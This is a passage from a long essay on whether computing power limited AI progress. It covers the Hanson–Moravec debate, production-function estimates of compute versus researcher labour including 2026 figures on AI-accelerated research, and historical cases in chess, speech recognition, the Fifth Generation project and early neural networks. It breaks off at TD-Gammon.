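In 1998, Hanson asked Moravec whether he would endorse dismissing most AI researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest, since this would speed up the field if the speed of the typical researcher's computer sets its pace.

Moravec replied that moving the computers from 99 per cent of AI sites to the other 1 per cent would have given each surviving site a hundred times more computing power. He called that an advantage of about seven years, but expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson answered that by Moravec's logic the survivors would still come out ahead. A hundredfold gain cut by 90 per cent still leaves ten times the power, which is worth more than three years if power doubles annually. A few days later Moravec sent a simple model of his intuition.

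### Four ways to spend $200 million a year

In this model a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the cost of computing power halves every year. Twenty halvings make power about a million times cheaper, so ordinary workstations become fast enough in about year 20. (If 100 MIPS is the figure for year 1, the twentieth halving comes in year 21, but this shifts all his dates equally.)

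Moravec began with 1,000 researchers, who cost $200 million a year with their workstations. He then dismissed some of them and spent their computer budgets on bigger computers for the rest, but he forgot to reallocate their salaries. If 500 people leave, that frees $50 million in salaries and $50 million in workstations, so each remaining researcher gets three times the original computing power instead of twice. In general, n remaining researchers can each have the computing power of 2,000/n − 1 workstations.

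| Researchers | Power each, by Moravec | Year of AI, by Moravec | Power each, with the full budget | Year of AI, with the full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 3 | 18.4 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 15 | 16.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 199 | 12.4 |

Including the omitted salaries adds at most one doubling, or one year. The rest of the difference in the last row is due to rounding.

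The correction seems to strengthen the case for dismissing people, but Moravec rejected the plan. His dates cover only the hardware, and someone also has to discover what to run on it. A thousand researchers working for 20 years put in 20,000 researcher-years, while ten working for 14 years put in 140. Moravec didn't think ten people could do enough trial and error. He wrote that information technology had advanced quickly because hundreds of thousands of workers had made mostly small contributions, many of them by luck, and that "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

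He also doubted that the early result would be very useful. In year 14 the AI would need a computer costing $10 million a year, and few jobs are worth that much. At his rate of improvement, the cost would take six to seven years to fall to $100,000. By then the original thousand researchers would have suitable workstations anyway.

This is a sensible answer, but it weakens the claim that computing power is the bottleneck. If a shortage of people can also hold AI back, we have to ask how much each contributes. Moravec expected commercial competition to find the best trade-off between "faster typewriters and more monkeys".

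### A formula for research

Hanson said the model also needed the number of trials required, the cost of each, and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. A production function, an economist's formula for the output from given amounts of each input, would be even better. Adding researchers eventually makes each one less productive, because experiments take time and many discoveries depend on earlier ones. Hanson pointed out that otherwise the best plan would be to stop research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of people. A million people could supply Moravec's 20,000 researcher-years in about a week.

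A common production function for research is

R = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

R is the effective amount of research, K is compute and L is labour. The weight a, between 0 and 1, reflects the importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Economists call inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Kwa (2026), writing about AI research at Anthropic, compares substitutes to butter and margarine, and complements to left and right shoes. At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, R = K^a × L^(1 − a).

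Suppose compute and labour have equal weights and both start at 1. If labour grows and compute doesn't, research grows by these factors:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

At σ = 0.5, adding researchers can at most double the pace of research if compute stays fixed. With equal weights, the same limit applies if compute grows and the number of researchers doesn't.

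Moravec's four plans come out very differently once we put them through this formula. With the full budget and equal weights, they produce this much research per year, as a percentage of what the original thousand researchers produce:

| Researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 93 | 87 | 75 |
| 125 | 74 | 48 | 23 |
| 10 | 57 | 14 | 2 |

Dismissing people helps only if compute has more weight than labour. At σ = 1, the best plan spends a share of the budget on compute equal to compute's weight, a. If a is two thirds, a funder should keep 667 researchers and give each of them the power of two workstations, which would produce about 6 per cent more research. The plan with ten researchers is best only if a is 0.995. So Moravec could have believed that compute mattered more than anything else in AI and still opposed dismissing nearly all the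 researchers.

But the formula treats compute as a pool that researchers can freely divide or combine, which they can't do for a program that steers a robot. The pace of some research depends on how many experiments of the necessary size a laboratory can run.

### Estimates from AI companies

Economists now ask whether AI systems that do research could speed up AI by themselves, or whether they would run short of compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that can easily use compute in place of people should then buy far more compute per employee. With σ = 2, a 10 per cent rise in wages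 relative to the price of compute leads to about 21 per cent more compute per employee.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They got 2.58, which makes compute and labour close substitutes. They then counted experiments near the size of the largest current models, instead of raw compute, because researchers may have to test their ideas at that size. The largest models had grown so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

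These answers are very far apart, and the data are too poor to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds constant the number of large experiments each company could run, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong.

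The figure of 2.58 is shaky too. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years since 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of all these checks as similar, but a figure below 1 would make compute and researchers complements rather than substitutes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive.

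If σ is below 1 and compute stays fixed, research effort can't rise above a certain limit, however many automated researchers a company runs. Whitfill and Wu show that runaway progress would then be possible only if discoveries made later ones so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could also have produced it. They find that implausible, and so far it hasn't happened. If σ is above 1, research effort has no such limit, and whether progress runs away depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find.

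Ho and Whitfill worked through the middle case, σ = 1, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They define the returns to research, r, so that doubling research input multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^r. If r is above 1, better AI can produce still better AI at an increasing pace. They give compute a weight of about 0.67 because AI companies seem to spend about two thirds of their research money on it and, in a competitive market, an input's share of spending should match its share of the contribution. If only labour grows, a third of the effect remains, which puts all their estimates of r below 1. Their growth rates for OpenAI give an r of about 0.96 before this reduction and 0.32 after it.

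The second decimal place in these estimates is unreliable. Compute and software improved together in these years, so gains that look like better software may have depended on growing compute, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out. The compute share is also partly a guess. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies track it, since it should rise as AI systems take over work from people.

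In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI was to an acceleration that would continue without any growth in compute or human labour. They calculated that this would require a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimated the actual figure at 9 per cent and thought it was rising. Naam (2026) was more sceptical, writing in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

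### Faster progress at Anthropic

Two months later, evidence from inside a company made some of these estimates look cautious. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to help from AI.

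If AI acts as extra research labour, we can use a production function to estimate how much extra labour a given speed-up requires. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that models improve through both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. With σ = 1, equal weights on labour and compute, and no extra compute for experiments, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the increase is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

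Tenfold here means that everyone works ten times faster, which is worth more than having ten times as many people. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that AI speeds up labour fourfold if the company would be equally happy with no AI assistance but employees who fit four hours of work into every hour. People who work faster can also get through a sequence of discoveries sooner, which Hanson's millions of late recruits could not do.

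In July, Kwa had worked in the other direction, from coding output to the pace of research. Anthropic's contributors were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, the researcher now gets √8, or 2.8, times as much done. Kwa put this figure into a function by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and compute 0.45, and found that research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 1.8. Kwa warned that AI may write longer or less useful code, which would lower the estimate.

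Cotra and Kwa both assume that σ is 1, so their agreement with METR's doubling doesn't test that assumption. But METR's result is some evidence against the idea that labour and compute are strong complements. With equal weights, σ = 0.5 and compute fixed, even unlimited labour can't make research more than twice as fast, and Cotra's account requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. Either compute and labour replace each other more easily than that, or Anthropic's researchers also got more compute.

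Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that research labour and compute probably grew together. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If labour and compute both triple, research triples under Greenblatt's function, and labour accounts for 55 per cent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, so AI labour would account for 44 per cent of the total.

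This argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, without measuring it. Extra chips may have become too expensive, or the company may have needed them to train models and serve customers. It is also unclear whether to credit compute or AI for any gains, since even on Tadepalli's account Anthropic bought the extra research compute because AI had made it more useful. Still, ruling out training compute doesn't rule out compute for experiments, and Moravec's complaint in the 1970s was about experiments.

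METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That doesn't show compute is unimportant, because a company that can keep buying it won't run short. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how fast its research compute grew.

Comparing companies that spend different amounts on compute might help. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. But smaller companies can also learn from the leaders' models, so their results don't show how well talent alone replaces compute. Ho and Whitfill suggest a cleaner test, in which a laboratory gives researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compares how many useful improvements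 they find. Checking whether those improvements also work in the largest models would require a training run of that size, which very few organisations can afford.

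## Chess, speech and Japan's Fifth Generation: projects with more computing power

Between 1960 and 1990, some projects got far more computing power than the rest of AI, though it was not assigned at random. Chess is the clearest case. IBM, Control Data, AT&T and Cray sponsored chess programs because, according to Moravec, the winners brought in millions of dollars' worth of free advertising. If weak computers held AI back, chess programs should have improved steadily while other programs stagnated. Chess programs did improve steadily, but faster machines were not the only reason.

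### How a chess program looks ahead

A chess program generates its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. A move by one player is called a ply. At a chosen depth the program stops and scores each position, for example by counting pieces and checking the safety of the kings. It then works backwards, assuming it will pick the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. Claude Shannon outlined this scheme in 1949.

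With about 30 legal moves in a position, searching four plies deeper means examining nearly a million times as many positions. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains how programmers reduced this work. Under the alpha-beta method, once a program finds one good reply to a bad move, such as a reply that captures the queen, it skips the other replies. If the program examines the best moves first, it can search about twice as deep with the same amount of work, and searching four plies deeper means examining at most about a thousand times as many positions.

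Programs also use quiescence search, which follows captures beyond the normal depth until one side runs out of them or declines to continue. Without it, a program might count a pawn it has just won and miss that it is about to lose its queen. In an early test, quiescence search helped as much as searching four plies deeper, yet it usually makes the search only two to four times larger.

Without these ideas, chess programs would have needed vastly more computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, searched close to 40 billion positions for each move, and Hsu estimated that alpha-beta made its search up to 40 billion times faster. Moravec estimated that search grew only ten-million-fold between the first chess programs and Deep Blue. McCarthy was one of several people who thought of alpha-beta in the early years of AI, so he had good reason to value ideas over speed.

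But alpha-beta saves less in a small search than in a large one. If a slow computer can examine only 10,000 positions, the method makes its search at most about 10,000 times faster. Alpha-beta also makes faster hardware more useful. On Hsu's figures, a ten-million-fold increase in speed adds about nine plies with alpha-beta and fewer than five without it. We therefore can't divide the credit neatly between the algorithm and the hardware.

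### From the IBM 704 to Kasparov

Alex Bernstein's program of the late 1950s ran on an IBM 704 and, in Moravec's words, "played atrociously". Many early programmers tried to make their programs choose and judge moves as people do. Hsu credits Chess 4.5, from Northwestern University, with showing in the late 1970s that raw speed might work better. In early 1977 the Northwestern program, running on a Control Data Cyber 176, won the Minnesota Open against strong amateurs. Moravec described the Cyber as about 20 times as fast as the computers used for earlier chess programs.

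Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 75% against them. The Deep Blue team estimated that a tenfold increase in speed added 200 points, so the Cyber's twentyfold advantage would add about 260, more than a whole class in the American rating system.

Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories tested the effect of search depth directly. The Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge* describes Belle, a computer with special circuits for chess that he built with Joe Condon. In the late 1970s he had Belle play 20-game matches against a copy of itself that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which scored 5.5 out of 20 against the five-ply version. Only the depth differed, so this is good evidence that more computation caused better play. In further matches the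 gain from each extra ply shrank once Belle's rating passed about 2,000.

Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, give the speeds of the machines that followed:

| Machine | First played | Positions per second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought | 1988 | 700,000 to 2 million | First machine to beat a grandmaster in a tournament |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 4 to 7 million | Beat the Danish national team 3–1 in 1993 |
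| Deep Blue, first version | 1996 | 50 to 100 million | Lost to Kasparov 4–2 |
| Deep Blue, second version | 1997 | 100 to 200 million | Beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 |

Moravec put the best program's rating at 800 in 1956 and over 2,700 in 1997. He attributed the gain to "a handful of good ideas", stored openings and endings, careful adjustment of the scores, and especially the ten-million-fold increase in search. That increase is seven factors of ten, so by the Deep Blue team's rule it accounts for about 1,400 of the 1,900 points. This supports Moravec's emphasis on search, although the rule applies only to programs that already use alpha-beta.

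McCarthy, by contrast, thought chess programs substituted computation for understanding. He complained that Deep Thought had needed millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster it beat (McCarthy 1989). This is true if we count only the positions that a grandmaster consciously considers. Moravec's estimate that Deep Blue had a thirtieth of a brain's power includes unconscious work, and it assumes that each position takes 16,000 ordinary instructions. Hsu's figure is up to 40,000, which would raise the estimate of Deep Blue's power from 3 million MIPS to as much as 8 million, or about a twelfth of Moravec's figure for the brain.

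In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) also wrote that the strong programs of the day relied mainly on ideas from the 1950s and 1960s. If he was right, much of what separated them from the feeble programs of the 1960s was speed, which supports Moravec's argument. This doesn't answer McCarthy's complaint that chess had stopped teaching researchers anything about intelligence. But it does help explain why machines couldn't play strong chess earlier, since people had most of the necessary ideas and were waiting for hardware.

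### Why speed was not enough against Kasparov

A fast machine could still lose badly to someone who knew its weaknesses. In 1984 David Levy, an International Master, won all four games against Cray Blitz, a program of about the same strength running on a Cray supercomputer. In 1996 Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, but he worked out its weaknesses and won the last two. Hsu blamed gaps in the machines' knowledge of chess, which a human opponent could find and exploit.

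Before the 1997 rematch, IBM's team roughly doubled Deep Blue's speed by adding chips and making each one faster. But the team spent most of its time on the evaluation function, which scores positions. It increased the number of features the function could recognise from about 6,400 to over 8,000, often in response to mistakes in particular games. Hsu thought further work on the software could have made the search two to four times faster, but the team preferred to add chess knowledge.

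Smaller versions of Deep Blue, which had 24 chips in both 1996 and 1997, give a rough idea of how much the knowledge helped. The 1996 version scored 2.5 points out of 6 against three grandmasters. The 1997 version, whose chips were only about a quarter faster, scored 3 out of 4 against two others. The full machine's results against Kasparov imply a gain of nearly 180 Elo points, while doubling the speed should add only 60 or 70. These results come from very few games, and Kasparov played some of his badly, but they fit the team's judgement that by 1996 better evaluation would help more than a faster search.

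None of this makes chess a good model for AI in general, because its rules are simple and complete, a program can test itself in thousands of games, and everybody agrees on who won. Chess attracted talented programmers as well as fast machines. Hanson's objection also applies, since companies lent their computers to a field where more speed visibly helped. *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991), a discussion at a leading AI conference, described computer chess as underappreciated by other AI researchers, partly because brute force had worked so well.

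### What a tenfold increase buys

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) looked for the same pattern in five fields. They collected data on each system's performance and computing power, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. In the last column below, 100 per cent would mean that computing power predicted performance perfectly.

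| Field | Change with ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 more Elo points | 88 per cent |
| Go | 246 more Elo points | 49 per cent |
| Weather forecasts | Error smaller by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 73 to 94 per cent |
| Protein folding | 6.7 more points out of 100 | 87 per cent |
| Oil exploration by BP | Success rate of wells higher by 43 percentage points | 85 per cent |

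On a logarithmic scale, going from 10 units of computing power to 100 brings the same improvement as going from 10 million to 100 million, so exponential growth in computing power produced only steady gains. The computing power that chess programs used grew by 38 per cent a year, or tenfold about every seven years. At 242 points for each tenfold increase, programs should have gained about 34 points a year, and they actually gained an average of 37.6. Chess follows this pattern because each extra ply multiplies the work. Weather forecasters face a similar problem because they divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the blocks' size in all three dimensions makes eight times as many.

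The last column can overstate the share of progress that computing power caused, because a line fitted to computing power alone also credits it with anything that rose alongside it, such as improvements in programmers' methods. In the same way, children's shoe sizes would explain much of the variation in their vocabulary, because both increase with age. Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this by counting the changes in algorithms needed to use bigger machines as part of computing power's contribution.

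They defend their causal reading by citing experiments within each field. For example, the US weather agency can test whether a faster computer would improve a forecast by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. They also checked whether changes in computing power from one system to the next went with changes in performance. For Go the effect held up well, at 209 points per tenfold increase. For chess it fell to 93 points, and changes in computing power explained only 3 per cent of the variation, with a typical error of more than 1,700 Elo points. Errors that large make the check weak evidence either way, and Belle's matches against itself are better evidence for chess.

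In Go, the value of a faster machine depended heavily on the method. Programmers struggled for decades to write a good evaluation function, so searching deeper helped less than in chess. In 2006 they got around this with Monte Carlo tree search, in which the program plays many partly random games from a position to the end and counts how often it wins. Two years later the creators of MoGo, which used this method, moved it to supercomputers because they now had a method that could use the extra computing power. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo had roughly 7,500 times Deep Blue's computing power, but it also had neural networks to judge positions.

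### Speech: a program for a machine nobody had

From 1971 to 1976 ARPA paid several groups of speech researchers to build systems that could understand connected sentences from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with errors of meaning in fewer than 10 per cent of sentences. ARPA told the researchers to plan for a supercomputer, although they had none to themselves. The goals allowed a system to take a few times as long as the speech itself on a machine of 100 MIPS. Laboratories had about 1 MIPS, so the researchers could write programs that took hundreds of times as long as the speech on their own machines.

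Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University, met the goals in 1976. It knew 1,011 words and understood about 95 per cent of its test sentences, from five speakers. It needed only about 30 million instructions for each second of speech, perhaps a tenth of what the goals allowed. On a 1.5-MIPS PDP-10, a three-second sentence would take about a minute. McCarthy had challenged Moravec to produce this kind of demonstration, in which a slow computer runs a working method once. Harpy also makes Moravec's 1978 survey look out of date, since he credited speech programs with vocabularies of a hundred words.

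Harpy's method reduced the amount of computation it needed. The program's builders combined every sentence it could accept, and the ways of pronouncing each word, into one network of about 15,000 states. To understand a sentence, Harpy looked for the path through the network that best matched the sound. Dragon, an earlier program by James Baker at the same university, had followed every path, but Harpy kept only those whose scores were close to the best so far, a technique now called beam search. The grammar also made the task easier by allowing only about 33 words, on average, at each point in a sentence.

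Dragon also used a hidden Markov model, a method that later became dominant in speech recognition. The model represents a word as a chain of states, with tables giving the probability of moving from one state to another and of hearing a particular sound in each. A program can learn these probabilities from recordings, so nobody has to write rules for how each word sounds.

By 1992 Carnegie Mellon had Sphinx II, which recognized several thousand words from any English speaker. According to Moravec, it learned its tables from hundreds of hours of speech by thousands of volunteers. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits.

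If Sphinx II ran in real time, it used at most about four times as many instructions per second of speech as Harpy had. That increase is small relative to the improvement, which suggests that data and better models contributed more than extra computation during recognition. Users still needed faster machines, because they would not wait a minute for each sentence.

However, a laboratory in 1976 probably could not have trained Sphinx II, even with the program and the volunteers. As a rough illustration, suppose a training program goes through 300 hours of speech ten times and does as much work on each second as Harpy did. That would take about ten years at 1 MIPS and five weeks at 100 MIPS. Uncompressed, the recordings would also fill about 35 gigabytes at 16,000 two-byte samples per second, which is more than a hundred of the largest disk drives of the mid-1970s.

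Speech recognition therefore partly supports the bottleneck claim. Researchers had the central idea by the mid-1970s, and cheaper storage and faster machines let them apply it to much more data. They also improved their models in those 15 years, so hardware wasn't the only constraint. Results remained modest for some time. McCarthy noted in 2007 that an airline's telephone system could recognise flight numbers and city names, but that most people who had tried talking to their computers had gone back to the keyboard and mouse.

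### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. Its planners wanted computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason from large stores of knowledge, and they chose logic programming for this. A logic program consists of facts and rules, much like an expert system, and the computer runs it by drawing conclusions from them.

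The project measured speed in logical inferences per second (LIPS), where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. The planners aimed for between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS and estimated that one inference took 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions. Their first workstation, in the mid-1980s, ran at about 30,000 LIPS. By 1992 they had parallel machines with up to 512 processors, and the fastest exceeded 100 million LIPS.

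The engineers reached the lower end of their speed target, but the project did not achieve conversation or translation. Researchers did use one of the parallel machines to settle open questions about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure, by searching through possible multiplication tables. Companies showed little interest in the hardware, partly because ordinary workstations had improved quickly, and in 1992 the ministry offered the software to anyone for free.

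Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish researcher in computational intelligence, cited the Fifth Generation project against Moravec in the 1998 commentary that Hanson had opened. The project had emphasised how many LIPS its machines would provide, Duch wrote, and "not much came out of it". He thought intelligent machines needed speed but also the right structure. For chess, that structure was fairly simple, a graph and a search guided by rules of thumb. It was more complex for Go, and much more so for everyday thinking, where programs would have to represent complicated knowledge, time and space.

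Moravec replied that scale mattered much more than most AI researchers believed, but he did not discuss the Fifth Generation. He asked whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, whereas he estimated that AI's computers had been a hundred million times less powerful than the human brain. He also cited the progress of mobile robots since the 1980s.

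The mouse example is an argument that a large brain is necessary, which Duch hadn't denied. It doesn't show that a large brain is enough, and Moravec himself says elephants have brains about five times as large as ours. The robots are better evidence, but they concern a different field with different methods.

Moravec could have given a stronger answer using the project's own numbers. At 100 instructions per inference, 100 million LIPS is 10,000 MIPS, only a ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain. By the same conversion, the workstation of the mid-1980s ran at about 3 MIPS, not much more than a standard Lisp machine. For much of its ten years, the project was still trying to build powerful computers. The fastest arrived at the end, so researchers had little time to experiment on them.

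This defence is only partly convincing. By Moravec's own estimates for vision programs, 10,000 MIPS was enough to find three-dimensional objects in clutter, so the final machines could have done something impressive with a suitable method. They were fast at logical inference, where the combinatorial explosion cancels most of the benefit of extra speed. In the same years, speech recognition was improving through learned probabilities on much cheaper hardware.

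The Fifth Generation is therefore good evidence that computing speed isn't enough without a suitable program. A shortage of computing power could still have held back researchers with better methods, so the project doesn't refute the bottleneck claim. It is also evidence against funding hardware for people who have already settled on one way of using it.

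## Neural networks in the 1980s and 1990s

Neural networks offer a better test of whether computing power held AI back than the Fifth Generation project does, because researchers already had the method that later succeeded. By 1986 researchers had popularised backpropagation, which still trains nearly every large AI system, and by 1989 a network was reading handwritten digits. Most of the field lost interest in neural networks during the 1990s, and they became dominant only after 2012. If weak computers were the main obstacle to progress, that should be true of those years.

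### How backpropagation works

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by the strength of its connection, called a weight, and adds up the results. It then converts the total, x, into a number between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training examples give the right answers only for the output units, so the difficulty is working out how to change the weights of the hidden units, which lie between input and output.

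An example network has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit. The input is 1, the two weights are 0.5 and 1, and the right answer is 1.

1. The program runs the network forward. The hidden unit applies the curve to 0.5 and gets 0.622. The output unit applies it to 1 × 0.622 and gets 0.651, which is 0.349 too low.
2. It multiplies this error by the slope of the curve at the output unit, 0.227, and gets an error signal of 0.079. The slope matters because a unit on a flat part of the curve barely responds to a change in its weights.
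3. It passes the signal backwards by multiplying it by the weight in between, 1, and by the hidden unit's slope, 0.235. The hidden unit's signal is 0.019.
4. It changes each weight by the signal of the unit it leads to, times the value it carries. The second weight rises by 0.079 × 0.622 = 0.049 and the first by 0.019 × 1 = 0.019.

The output is now 0.659, slightly closer to 1. A real program repeats this for thousands of examples, usually with smaller steps.

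Without backpropagation, a program could change one weight slightly at a time and check whether the answer improves. A network with 18,629 weights would need 18,629 trial calculations per example, while backpropagation takes about as much work as three of them. This reduces the work by a factor of about 6,000, as much as 19 years of hardware improvement would if speed doubled every 18 months.

In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks*, Schmidhuber (2022) credits the Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa with publishing the core of backpropagation in 1970. Yann LeCun, who built the digit readers described below, blames slow computers for part of the delay before the method became popular (*Deep Learning Hardware*, 2019). He notes that earlier networks used units that were either on or off because multiplication took too much computing time. Backpropagation needs units whose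 output changes smoothly, and he thinks these became practical only when workstations approached a million multiply-and-add steps per second.

### NETtalk

One of the best-known early networks ran well below that speed. *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network trained to turn spelling into speech sounds. It took seven letters at a time as input, with 29 input units per letter, and had 80 hidden units and 26 output units that described the sound of the middle letter. On a VAX-11/780, a network of this kind with 10,000 weights learned from about two letters a second. That is roughly 60,000 multiply-and-add steps per second, a sixteenth of LeCun's threshold, so the threshold can't have been strict.

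After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's speech, NETtalk got 95 per cent of the sounds right. On 439 new words from the same child, it got 78 per cent right. A version with 120 hidden units learned the 1,000 most common English words and then scored 77 per cent on a dictionary of 20,012 words. After five training passes through the dictionary, it scored 90 per cent. If the words averaged seven letters, those five passes would have taken the VAX about 11 days.

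Sejnowski and Rosenberg wrote that their computing resources limited them to small networks, and that they could train one with a seven-letter window in a few days. When they tried an eleven-letter window, the network scored 97.5 per cent on the common words, compared with 95 per cent for seven letters, so more computing power would have improved their results somewhat. A second layer of hidden units helped a little with new words.

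### Reading digits with a convolutional network

LeCun joined Bell Laboratories in 1988, and the following year his group published two networks that read handwritten digits from US zip codes. Both were convolutional networks. Le Cun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, describe the second. (He then spelled his name Le Cun.)

The network's design assumes that a feature worth detecting in one part of a picture, such as a short vertical stroke, is worth detecting everywhere. Each detector in the first layer covers a patch of 5 by 5 points and has 26 weights, one for each point and one that sets its threshold. The network applies the detector at 576 positions and records the results in a grid called a feature map. Four detectors produce four maps. The next layer averages each block of 2 by 2 results, which halves the map's resolution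 in each direction and makes the network less sensitive to a digit's exact position. Another layer then detects combinations of strokes in these smaller maps, and a second round of averaging follows. Ten output units, one per digit, combine the resulting values.

Because units share weights in this way, the first layer has only 104 different weights for its 2,304 units. If each unit had its own connection to every point of the 28 by 28 input, the layer would need about 1.8 million weights, far too many to set reliably from fewer than 10,000 examples. It would also need about 30 times as much calculation.

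The network had 98,442 connections and 2,578 adjustable weights. Its training set held 7,291 handwritten and 2,549 printed digits, and 30 passes through the set took about three days on a Sun SPARCstation 1. The trained network misread 3.4 per cent of the test digits. Faster training could not have fixed many of these errors, because about half came from the earlier step that cuts a zip code into separate digits, and about another quarter came from wrong labels.

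### A van that learned to steer

In the late 1980s Dean Pomerleau, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, had access to Warp, the fast parallel machine that the university's robot vehicle carried. *Neural Network Simulation at Warp Speed* (Pomerleau, Gusciora and colleagues, 1988) reported that Warp trained networks at 17 million connections per second. That is about 850 times the speed of the VAX used for NETtalk.

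*ALVINN* describes a network that Pomerleau trained on Warp to steer a van. The network took in a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a coarser image from a laser range finder. It had 29 hidden units, and 45 of its output units represented different steering directions. Pomerleau trained it with 40 passes through 1,200 artificial pictures of roads. The network then drove the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods. Another group at the university drove the same course twice as fast with hand-written vision software, which had taken many months to develop. Training the network took half an hour.

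The half hour does not include writing the program that drew the roads. Pomerleau later reported in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that drawing the pictures took about six hours on a Sun-4 workstation and the training itself took 45 minutes. By then Sun-4s had replaced Warp in the van. He had also found a better method that needed less computing power, in which a person drove for about five minutes while the network learned to copy the steering. A careful driver never shows the network how to recover from a mistake, so the program shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, as if the van had strayed, and calculated the right steering for each.

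The new network had five hidden units, and training it took about one thirty-fifth as much computation as before. It drove at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Here a cleverer way of making training examples more than made up for the loss of a fast computer, but only on roads like those the network had trained on. On one dirt road, the network learned to steer by a ditch on the right. When the van came back with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side.

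### TD-Gammon

Gerald Tesauro of IBM found a task, backgammon, in which a program could produce its own examples. His network, TD-Gammon, estimated the chance of winning from any position, chose the move that led to the best estimate, and played against itself. It learned by temporal-difference learning, in which each estimate is the target for the one before it. If the network estimates a 60 per cent chance of winning and then, after the next turn, 70 per cent, the program adjusts the weights so that the first position would score closer to 70. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the last estimate.

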